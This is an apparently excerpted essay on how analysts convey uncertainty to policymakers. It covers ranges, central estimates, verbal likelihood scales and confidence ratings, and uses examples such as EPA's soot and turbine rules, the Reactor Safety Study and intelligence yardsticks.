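The study probably understates the effect of rounding small probabilities, because errors in them barely affect the kind of accuracy score it used. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On that score, rounding a well-calibrated 60% to 70% adds an average penalty of 0.01, while rounding 0.1% to 1% adds less than 0.0001, though the second change would matter much more to the official with the chemical plant. The study also did not test what officials understood from the forecasts. It is therefore better to keep the digits in the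 calculation, round for display only as far as the noise requires, and avoid sorting probabilities into a few wide bins.

### What the ends of a range mean

The analyst can give more than one range for the same spill risk, with a 90% chance that the true risk is between 0.015% and 0.67%, and a 50% chance that it is between 0.05% and 0.2%. An official who sees "0.05% to 0.2%" without the 50% may take it as the limits of what is possible, when the analyst thinks the true risk is as likely to be outside that range as inside it.

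Ranges also differ in what they cover. The range of 0.8% to 1.2% for the old machines in the first section covers only the chance variation in a count of failures. It does not account for errors common to all the records, such as plants failing to report breakdowns. Other ranges show the answers from two rival studies, or the results of assuming that industry builds two plants or four. These have no probability attached, and the truth can easily fall outside them. Because all kinds of range look the same on the page, the analyst has to state what each one covers.

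Whether to give a central value depends on where the range came from. If the analyst thinks some values are likelier than others, leaving out the central value loses that information, and readers may assume the midpoint instead. For the spill, the midpoint between 0.015% and 0.67% is about 0.34%, more than three times the analyst's central figure of 0.1%. A reader who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will see an even chance that the true figure is above 0.34%, while the analyst puts that chance at one in seven. If the ends come from two studies and nobody knows which is better, there is no basis for a central value. A printed central value is also easy to quote without its range. A complete statement for the spill might be: "About 0.1% a year. There are nine chances in ten that the true figure is between 0.01% and 0.7%, and figures near 0.1% are more likely than figures near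 either end."

### How readers take ranges

People who see only the two ends of a range differ substantially in how they think the values between them are distributed. In three studies of lay people reported in *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015), some participants treated all the values as about equally likely, while others assumed a bell shape. The more numerate participants tended to assume a bell shape. Adding a best estimate made that reading more common, and simple graphs reduced the differences between readers. It made little difference whether the range described a probability or an outcome.

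That is reasonable support for marking the middle of a range when the analyst knows where it is. But a bell shape on an ordinary scale is wrong for the spill estimate, because its most likely values are near the bottom of the range. A skewed range needs a sentence explaining that the most likely values are not in the middle.

Readers can also interpret an unexplained range to suit their own views. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely within an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and general reasoning ability did not account for the effect, which shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. The studies did not test officials. If the effect carries over to them, a minister given a range of 0.01% to 0.7% would focus on the lower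 figure if they disliked a regulation and the higher one if they favoured it. Saying which figures are more likely would be the simplest defence.

Analysts could instead summarize the range in a label such as "high uncertainty". Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues compared labels with numerical ranges in a 2012 paper, *Making Sense of Uncertainty*, which shares its title with the guide cited earlier. Participants given ranges were better at answering questions about a specific possible outcome. Labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might overlook among the numbers, but some participants gave the labels so much weight that they made choices inconsistent with their own values.

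Many analysts worry that giving a range will reduce their readers' trust. The main test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, which reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in all. People read a factual claim, for example about unemployment or global warming, with a numerical range, a verbal statement of uncertainty, or neither. One experiment was a preregistered replication, and another ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

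John Kerr and colleagues later found similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports two studies with 10,519 participants, using COVID-19 statistics and then economic and environmental ones. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the source. Saying that a number was uncertain without saying by how much could lower trust in both, though the effect varied between countries and topics.

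These studies are large and consistent, so fear of losing the public's trust is a weak reason to hide a range. They provide much less evidence about how a range would be received for a rule worth billions, because the participants were members of the public, the ranges were mostly modest, and nobody in the experiments had an interest in attacking the figure. Readers can also trust a range and still mistake its upper end for the forecast.

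### Manski's criticism of single figures

*Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2013), by Charles Manski and John Pepper, compares murder rates before and after the US Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976. In states that had the death penalty in 1977, the murder rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 residents in 1975 to 9.7 in 1977. In the other states, it fell from 8.0 to 6.9.

An analyst who assumes that nothing else changed in those two years compares the death penalty states before and after, and concludes that the penalty cut the rate by 0.6. One who assumes that the two groups of states were otherwise alike compares them in 1977 and concludes that it raised the rate by 2.8. A third, who assumes that murder rates in both groups would have moved in parallel without the penalty, concludes that it raised the rate by 0.5. All three use the same data, and each could publish a single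 figure to one decimal place. A legislator who read only one of them would not learn that even the direction of the effect depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

Manski found the same habit at the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. In March 2010 the office told Congress that the pending health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to the law. Manski retold a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist offering him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski proposed that the office publish a low and a high score instead of a single figure.

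Congress needs a single score for some purposes, since budget rules compare a bill's cost with a limit. The office could mark one figure as the official score and print the range beside it. Ranges based on weak assumptions can also be too wide to help anyone choose, as in the death penalty example, but the width is then the finding to report. An official who knows that the data don't show whether an effect is positive or negative can still decide on other grounds, and won't think a statistician has settled the matter.

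### A range that was too narrow

The Reactor Safety Study, an American study of nuclear accidents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released in October 1975, did publish ranges. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and multiplied their probabilities, much as in the spill example but with thousands of components. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper figure of about 1 in 3,000. It also drew curves showing how often accidents of a given size would occur, and judged their probabilities good to within a factor of five either way and their consequences to within a factor of four.

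The Commission later asked a group under physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were "in general, greatly understated". It blamed thin data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of putting numbers on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

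Common-cause failures matter because the failure probabilities of safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If a main valve and its backup each fail 1 time in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. If whatever disables one always disables the other, both fail 1 time in 1,000. When Rasmussen's team didn't know which was closer to the truth, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about 1 in 32,000. No evidence supports that midpoint, and once it enters a long calculation, nobody can tell it from a measurement.

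The Lewis group also called the study's executive summary a poor description of the report's contents. Most readers saw this summary, which compared the risk from a hundred reactors with the risk from meteorites. In January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

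The accident didn't prove the estimate wrong. American reactors have since passed 4,000 reactor-years of operation, and at a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about one in five. A single event gives little information about a rate that low, which is why the width of the range mattered so much.

The Commission kept using numbers. The Lewis group had praised the method of tracing failure chains and wanted regulators to use it more, and they did. An official in 1979 could reasonably have used the study to see which failures contributed most to the risk without relying on its estimate of the total.

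### How $22 billion to $46 billion became $46 billion

In February 2024 EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, against compliance costs of $590 million, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*. The subheading of the press release from EPA (2024) cited "up to $46B in net health benefits". The text cited up to 4,500 premature deaths prevented and as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, but none of the lower figures. *The Biden administration just set tougher standards for soot pollution*, an Associated Press story by Matthew Daly, reported the head of EPA as saying, without "up to", that the rule would have $46 billion in net health benefits.

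A reader of "up to $46 billion" can't tell whether the low end is $45 billion or zero. Here, the low end of $22 billion would have served the agency nearly as well. It still implies almost $40 of benefits for each dollar of compliance cost, so even if the estimate were thirty times too high, benefits would still exceed costs. Giving an official the low end and that margin would have been more informative than giving the maximum.

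The phrase "up to" also wrongly implied that $46 billion was a maximum, when it was the higher of two central estimates. EPA's ranges for deaths from particles come from two large epidemiological studies, each with its own estimate of how strongly particles raise the death rate. Each estimate could be too high or too low because of sampling error, and converting deaths into dollars adds more error.

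### EPA's decision to give no dollar figure

EPA stopped giving dollar estimates of health benefits with its rule on pollution from gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), published on 15 January. The final rule gave no such estimate, whereas the 2024 proposal had put long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to Reilly (2026) in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

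In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) argues that its past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone. It mainly criticizes the benefit-per-ton method, in which analysts multiply the tons of pollution a rule removes by an average dollar value per ton. A single national average doesn't show that the same ton does far more harm upwind of a large city than in empty country, or that weather and local chemistry change how much of it turns into particles.

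EPA adds that the link between exposure and death is less certain at low concentrations, and that as the air gets cleaner, more of the claimed benefit comes from places that already meet the standard. It criticizes its own past use of point estimates when it could have given only ranges or only emissions. It will continue to quantify emissions in tons, and says it will assign them a dollar value again once it is confident in the models.

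Parts of this are right. Like the spill estimate, a dollar benefit is calculated by multiplying several numbers (tons, exposure per ton, deaths per unit of exposure and dollars per death), and the uncertainty grows with each multiplication. The 2024 press release did give an exaggerated impression. Even *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentary in The Regulatory Review that opposes the decision, accepts that EPA's past practice tended to exaggerate the benefits, but it argues that the agency can't correct this by leaving the benefits out.

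The fullest reply is Hubbell and Krupnick's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026). Neither is neutral. Bryan Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating benefits, and the economist Alan Krupnick criticized EPA in a 2006 review for leaving uncertainty out of its main analyses. Krupnick has been consistent, though, in wanting the ranges moved to the front.

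EPA has published ranges for decades. Its software produces percentiles for the number of deaths and illnesses and for their dollar value. EPA also tested how the results changed under other assumptions, such as counting only benefits above a given concentration, and elicited judgments from particle experts to check the link with mortality. Where it had two key studies, it reported both results and warned readers not to average them, because nobody knew which was more likely. The executive summary of its 2024 soot analysis (EPA, 2024) includes a table of avoided deaths and illnesses with 95% confidence intervals, but the press release left out the ranges.

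Hubbell and Krupnick respond that an air quality standard is a policy choice and doesn't mark the concentration below which harm stops. EPA's scientific reviews supported a relationship between concentration and harm with no threshold, though with growing uncertainty at the lowest levels. Jana Milford, who has worked on these analyses for more than 30 years, notes in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology) that EPA used the benefit-per-ton shortcut for rules with smaller effects and ran full simulations for larger ones, such as multistate limits on power plants. EPA's best argument against its old numbers therefore doesn't apply to many of the largest ones.

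Hubbell and Krupnick's most telling point is about costs. They count six lines on cost uncertainty in EPA's turbine analysis, which end by saying that the costs may be overestimates and do not quantify the uncertainty. The count is slightly harsh, because EPA concedes elsewhere in the analysis that its sample of recent turbines may not represent future ones, given demand from data centres. But EPA puts the present value of the added compliance costs at $19.4 million, at a 3% discount rate, which by Circular A-4's convention implies an accuracy of plus or minus $50,000. The agency had no data on what the required controls cost for smaller turbines, so it used the price of a more expensive technology and said the costs were probably too high. It does give a range for the savings from efficient turbines, $53.2 million to $106 million, but that range reflects only whether operators build two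 or four such turbines every five years.

If this kind of uncertainty rules out a dollar figure for benefits, it should also rule out these cost figures. EPA's analysis doesn't explain why it set a different standard for costs.

### What a missing number tells the reader

EPA's spokeswoman defended leaving out the dollar value of health benefits by saying, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" (Los Angeles Times, *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution*, 2026). Critics worry about how readers treat benefits described only in words beside costs given in figures. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told KIOS that benefits without a dollar amount are easier to ignore (*The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, argues that omission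 gives a false sense that the benefits are zero, and that even a wide range, such as $500 million to $1 billion, is more useful than nothing. Neither critic cites an experiment on officials, but the argument is plausible because a blank adds nothing to the total when an official subtracts costs from benefits.

EPA had options between giving a single dollar figure and giving none. Joseph Goffman, who ran its air office under President Biden, told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that the agency could express its doubts as a range, as it had before. It could also have stopped before converting deaths into dollars. The dollar value of a death avoided comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If people pay an average of $10 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, economists value one death avoided at $1 million. EPA has recently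 used $12 million. An official who distrusts this conversion could still give a range for the number of deaths, and Milford recommends reporting deaths and illnesses directly for this reason.

EPA estimates that in 2032 the turbine rule will cut nitrogen oxides by a net 15 to 296 tons compared with the old standard, but it doesn't estimate how many lives that would save. An official can't tell from the tonnage whether the rule saves several lives a year or none. The amounts are small, so the omission may not have mattered much for this rule, but it matters more as a precedent.

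Dropping the dollar figures could also have little effect on decisions. The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets the main air quality standards, and according to Mondaq, Congress mostly told the agency to regulate pollution without weighing costs against monetized health benefits. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that EPA had mostly used the figures to win support for its rules and that he doesn't expect the change to alter any outcome. Hubbell agrees that the change doesn't directly affect whether air quality standards are legal, but thinks the ranges helped EPA set its broader direction and explain to the public what a standard would do for their health.

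### Since January 2026

EPA has extended the practice. An internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) applied the new wording to all proposals from the air office. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that when EPA repealed the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, it published the repeal's cost savings and again put no value on health benefits. According to Issues in Science and Technology, EPA did the same when it weakened standards for waste incinerators and when it proposed relaxing controls on plants that sterilize equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen. Ethylene oxide is neither a fine particle nor ozone, so the omission now extends beyond the two pollutants EPA named in January.

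Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the mercury repeal in court in March 2026. Their case may test EPA's omission of health benefit estimates more directly than a case about air quality standards could, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that EPA must consider cost when it decides whether to regulate mercury emissions. A court could ask why an agency with an established method for estimating health benefits counted only the savings. Four groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, have petitioned EPA to reconsider the turbine rule.

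The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2024 soot standard, rejecting a challenge from states and industry (Lawrence 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*, reported 1 July) and refusing the administration's request to strike the standard down (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). EPA has said it will resume giving dollar values once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards, but it has set no date. Robinson expects the interim approach to last, because the agency has lost much of the staff and budget it would need to improve the estimates.

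## Words for likelihood and separate ratings of confidence

Analysts who don't want to give a figure, or even a range, often use a word. Calling a spill "unlikely" avoids false precision but leaves each reader to decide how unlikely it is. Several organizations have therefore adopted verbal scales, in which each approved word stands for a range of probabilities. The analyst judges the probability, say 30%, and writes the word for the range that contains it. The reader is then supposed to look up the word to find the range.

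Both steps lose information. On the American scale below, 30% becomes "unlikely", which covers anything from 20% to 45%. If the official doesn't check the scale, which may be in an appendix, she will rely on her own sense of the word.

### Three scales in use

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets out its likelihood scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees their agencies. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick", and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version.

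| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% |
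| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to under 100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An official who reads reports from more than one of these groups has to remember which scale each one uses.

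The IPCC's range for "likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything the IPCC would also call "very likely". This is logical, but people don't normally talk that way. A reader who sees "likely" will reasonably assume that a 95% chance would have been called "very likely". The American ranges meet end to end, which avoids the problem. The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who believes the chance is 22% has to round it to a neighbouring range, and one who believes it is exactly 50% has no word for it.

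The UK government says British analysts use words because readers might take a figure such as 55% as overly precise, when most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data. This is a fair objection to printing "55%", but a much weaker one to printing "55% to 75%", which is what "likely" already means on the yardstick. Words can also be too precise, because no British term covers a range as wide as 10% to 50%. An analyst who can't narrow the chance further than that has to choose a term narrower than her evidence allows.

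EFSA's probability scale has nine ranges, and experts choose several if they think one would overstate their knowledge. An expert who struggles to answer can start with all nine, which represents complete uncertainty, and then consider whether fewer would be enough. EFSA uses the scale only as an aid and prefers experts to give their own probability or range if they can.

### What readers take the words to mean

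Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, worked on a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet satellite states "a serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. According to the National Academies, their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) up to 4 to 1 (an 80% chance). They had agreed on the phrase but not on the probability, and readers could not have known this from the estimate.

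People agree more on the meaning of some likelihood words than others. In the 1960s the CIA's professional journal reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible". The survey is one of the few to include people who received such estimates.

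People can disagree widely about what "likely" means, though, when the probabilities in question may be tiny. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2006) shows results, which Morgan had published in 1998, from members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board who put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The question was how probable it had to be that a substance causes cancer in people before a given word applied. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five. If the strictest member had kept "likely" for chances above 50%, for example, the most lenient would have used it for a chance of 1 in 20,000. Some members would even have applied "not likely" to a higher probability than others would have called "likely".

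The committee was small, and the range depends only on the two most extreme answers, so it probably exaggerates the disagreement between typical members. But the members were EPA's senior scientific advisers, and an official could easily have gotten her advice from someone at either extreme. The intelligence officers may have agreed more because they were thinking of invasions and elections, where chances of 1 in 20,000 rarely come up.

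The CIA's respondents and EPA's advisers used words without an official scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether publishing a scale solves the problem. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, they asked volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assign a number to each probability word. The volunteers' answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

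In 2014 Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test on laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with its table of definitions. The other saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to a 2016 note on the study for an IPCC meeting, people in every sample read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

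Printing the range beside the word helped. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that 27% of readings were correct with the table alone and 40% with the range in the sentence. Adding the range takes only a few characters, but most readings were still wrong. Budescu told them that people may have let their own view of the event affect their answers. A reader who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent might understand "greater than 90%" and still answer 70%. So the 40% probably understates how many understood the message, and some of the remaining errors come from disbelief, which no format will fix.

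Putting the range next to each word helps readers much more than putting it elsewhere. Researchers ran a similar online experiment on 924 people, using sentences from intelligence reports and the American scale. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time with the words alone and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after each word. Neither a table that readers could open with a click nor a note that appeared when the cursor passed over the word made much difference. Most readers will probably ignore a scale printed only once, in a box at the front of a report.

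The Institute of Medicine cites work by Michael Smithson and colleagues, who found that readers varied more in how they interpreted negative phrases such as "very unlikely" than positive ones, and that double negatives confused them most. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also adjust a word according to how bad the outcome would be, so "unlikely" could mean one thing for a late delivery and another for a dam failure. They suggest stating both sides of a risk, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. When the hazard is unfamiliar, this also gives readers a positive phrase to check the negative one against. *Lost in translation?* compares British and Chinese members of the public, and finds that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did and varied more among themselves.

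One response is to fit the scale to how readers already understand the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, measured what people took each word to mean and set the ranges to match. People understood these scales better than those then used by the IPCC and the American and British agencies. The UK government now says its yardstick matches an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. A fitted scale can't do much for a word such as "possible", which readers interpret differently, and it doesn't help readers whose interpretations are far from the average. Printing the number helps those readers more.

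### Words and numbers among security professionals

Intelligence agencies have long worried that officials will treat a numerical probability as more precise than it is. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this concern with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants read assessments that gave probabilities in either words or numbers, then judged proposed actions. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what the agencies feared. Perhaps the other 40% is harder to overlook when readers see "60%" than when they see "likely."

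The same paper found, however, that participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident if they used numbers than if they used words, and the effect was largest among the least accurate participants. Friedman and colleagues think that training could correct this. An agency that moves from words to numbers should therefore expect its readers to adjust immediately and its inexperienced analysts to need practice, ideally with feedback on how their earlier estimates turned out.

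These were survey experiments with hypothetical decisions, but the participants were relevant specialists, which is rare in this field. The results agree with what David Mandel and Daniel Irwin found among nonspecialists. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), they gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers, or as words with numbers. Words alone did worst on every measure of agreement with the intended meaning. Adding numbers fixed most of the problem. Words with numbers did no better than numbers alone, so on this evidence the words add nothing, though they may do no harm.

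Irwin and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2023) included 41 working intelligence analysts and a much larger group of nonexperts. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most nonexperts also preferred numbers, while the analysts split about evenly. Participants gave a best estimate of what "likely" or "unlikely" meant and, a few tasks later, its upper and lower limits. About a quarter of the analysts and over half of the nonexperts gave inconsistent answers. A quarter of the analysts is about ten people, so the share could easily be quite different in another group.

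In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began using percentages to express likelihood in two of its main product lines. It paired each percentage with a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency eventually dropped the experiment, and the CIA's journal later published an account of it and its lessons.

### Confidence as a separate rating

Both machine briefs from the first section fall under "almost no chance" on the American scale, although one is based on records and the other on an engineer's guess. A verbal scale for likelihood can't show that difference, so the IPCC and the intelligence agencies add a confidence rating.

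The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on two judgments. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. They also ask authors to write a traceable account of how they reached the rating, and suggest that each member of a team write down a judgment before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

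They then tie the form of a finding to how much the authors know. If the authors can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a level of confidence. If they know only the direction or the order of magnitude, they should add a level of confidence where they can. If they can give a range, they should give the probability that the true value lies inside it, where possible. They should state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't mention confidence.

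The IPCC's rules protect well against false precision, because they stop authors from attaching "very unlikely" to a guess. But a summary of the two engineers' disagreement about the untested machine could then be "limited evidence, low agreement", with no likelihood. That is honest, but the official can't compare it with the failure rate at which the expensive guard becomes worth buying. She needs the engineers' two figures as well.

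*Confident, likely, or both?* examines three special reports that the IPCC published after its Fifth Assessment Report. It notes criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment, and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. The use of confidence terms had already been growing, and it continued to grow in the special reports.

In intelligence, confidence has a looser definition. Under ODNI's directive, an analyst's confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low. UK government analysts follow a more specific process, using a tool to evaluate the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the situation. They then rate their confidence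 as high, moderate or low and state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

The British rating, unlike the IPCC's, accounts for volatility. An analyst with excellent sources on a ceasefire may still rate a judgment lower because the ceasefire could break down tomorrow. An official who takes that rating to mean weak sources might order more collection when she needs a new estimate next week. The accompanying statement should prevent this mistake, so it is more useful to her than the rating.

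A National Intelligence University paper (2024), released by the government five years after it was finished, gives a candid account of how US intelligence agencies have rated confidence. It traces the problems to estimates from 2000 to 2002 that stated confidence without defining it, including the flawed one on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Congress then required analysts to express their uncertainty or confidence properly, and a 2007 directive made this a standard, again without defining confidence. The agencies mostly agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them. All put most weight on the quality of sources, while some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products appeared to default to "moderate". Critics added that confidence levels give a false sense of precision because they borrow a statistical term for something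 that nobody has calculated.

### "Unlikely, low confidence"

Suppose an official reads that a rival state is "unlikely to attack this year (low confidence)". On the American scale, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Say the analyst's best estimate is 30%. The low confidence rating should mean that this estimate is based on thin evidence and could change a lot with better evidence, without altering the 30% itself.

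Readers can easily misread a statement that an attack is "unlikely", made with "low confidence", in at least two ways. One reader takes "low confidence" as a further reason to doubt that the attack will happen, and puts its probability near 10%. Another thinks the analysts don't trust their own "unlikely", and puts it near 50%. If a precaution is worth its cost at any probability above 25%, the first reader skips it and the second takes it, but neither has acted on the estimate in the document.

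According to the National Intelligence University paper, senior officials' questions revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to separate the two, and the 2015 directive forbids them to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. The paper concludes that the disputes continued anyway.

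Irwin and Mandel's 2023 experiments tested whether people keep likelihood and confidence separate. Participants gave numerical ranges for statements that carried different confidence ratings. The ratings moved the centre of the range more than they changed its width, among both intelligence analysts and nonexperts, although low confidence should widen the range without moving its centre. If even analysts merge the two scales, stating them in separate sentences is unlikely to be enough to keep readers from doing so.

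Scientists who write for the IPCC did better on a related test. In a survey, they correctly gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", although their ranges only partly agreed with the IPCC's definitions. They had the advantage of belonging to the organization that wrote the rules, and officials outside it lack that training.

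It is also unclear how independent the two ratings can be. The National Intelligence University paper gives an example with imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia", but not with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. The evidence therefore limits the likelihood an analyst can claim, so readers have some reason to let one rating influence how they interpret the other.

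The best fix seems to be the one in Friedman and Zeckhauser's work on analytic confidence, which replaces the single rating with plain statements about three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. When they tested this on national security professionals, each kind of statement affected the professionals' judgments of a high-stakes decision differently. For the attack, the analyst could write: "We put the chance at about 30%. This rests on one source. A second report, due in March, could move it below 10% or above 60%." The official can see from this that waiting until March may be worth it, which she could not tell from a rating of "low confidence."

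### Scoring the inputs one by one

A single confidence rating is especially crude for a calculated estimate, since some inputs may be solid and others guesses. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation to address this in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three might be "0.1", "per year" and "a factor of three either way". Assessment is a judgment of how far to rely on the figure. Pedigree rates how people arrived at the figure, with scores from 0 to 4 on several criteria.

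The criteria vary with the subject. A common set covers how closely the thing measured matches what the analyst wants to know, how much direct data there is, how sound the method was, and whether anyone checked the result independently. For data, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, a small one 3, figures from a model 2, an educated guess 1 and crude speculation 0.

The chemical plant in the previous section shows what this adds, because the analyst gave all three probabilities the same range. Suppose the figure for tank leaks comes from a few years of the plant's own inspections, the figure for staff missing a leak from drills at another plant, and the figure for the retaining wall from an engineer who looked at the drawings. The scores might be as follows.

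| Input | Match to the question | Data | Method | Independent check | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank leaks (0.1) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Nobody notices in time (0.2) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The leak gets past the wall (0.05) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

All three inputs look equally uncertain from their ranges, but the scores show that the wall's range is itself little better than a guess. The official can therefore spend a small budget on having the wall inspected. Jeroen van der Sluijs, who co-wrote the Dutch guidance, and his colleagues have developed this use of the scores. They plot each input's score against its contribution to the uncertainty of the result, which makes it easy to see which inputs matter most and have the weakest evidence behind them.

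The scores are judgments, and two analysts will not always agree on them. The totals are also slightly falsely precise, because the step from 0 to 1 may not be worth the same as the step from 3 to 4. The table belongs in the technical report, and the summary for a busy official needs only one sentence drawn from it, such as "the weakest figure is the one for the wall, which nobody has tested".

### Very low probabilities

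Verbal scales work worst for rare disasters. The IPCC's lowest term covers 0 to 1%, and the lowest term on the British yardstick covers anything up to about 5%. The American scale starts at 1%, so strictly speaking it has no term for the chemical plant's 0.1%.

When the harm is large, the difference between a 0.001% chance and a 1% chance matters a great deal, though for most purposes both mean "don't plan on it". If the spill would cost $50 million to clean up, preventing a 1-in-a-million annual chance of it is worth $50 a year, and preventing a 5% annual chance is worth $2.5 million a year. British analysts would call both a "remote chance". The analyst's full range for the spill, 0.015% to 0.67%, also fits inside the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", although its top is about 45 times its bottom.

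European aviation regulators use powers of ten to define words for the likelihood of equipment failures in their guidance on certifying large aircraft. "Remote" means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and "extremely improbable" means less than 1 in a billion. Engineers who share these definitions can use the words safely, but an official who moves from aviation to intelligence, where "remote" can mean 1 in 20, could misjudge a risk by a factor of thousands.

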